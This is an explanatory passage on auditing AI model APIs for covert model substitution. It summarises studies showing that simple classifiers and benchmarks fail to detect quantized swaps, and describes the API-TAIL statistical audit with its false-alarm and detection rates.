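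### Checking for a substituted model

A company that serves other developers' models has a reason to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect such a substitution. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its 8-bit version's text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was little help either, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

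Requiring identical answers has the opposite problem. Cai and colleagues ran two models on their own computers, always taking the most probable token, and sent the same 100 prompts to several companies offering those models. The outputs never matched exactly. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but these also varied with the hardware and the serving program. A dishonest company could withhold the log-probabilities, or use the real model only for prompts that look like a test.

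Honest companies also choose their own temperatures, add hidden instructions, or penalize repetition, and these choices shift probabilities much more than rounding does. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an endpoint with a list of legitimate settings. The audit needs only the returned text and a local copy of the advertised model. It scores how improbable each response is under that copy, in standard deviations from the average expected for text the copy generates. It then fits one temperature to the whole batch, which removes most of the shift that honest settings cause, and counts the responses that still score above 3. The alarm threshold is high enough that each legitimate setting on the list would exceed it at most 5% of the time.

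With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. Two earlier text-based tests caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on once their thresholds allowed for the same legitimate settings. But the audit almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when responses were long.

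The results depend on which settings the list includes. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from the list, the audit wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-response trials. They also list some 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate, and endpoints serving 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit of short responses. A customer who pays for full precision would have to remove those versions from the list and calculate a new threshold.
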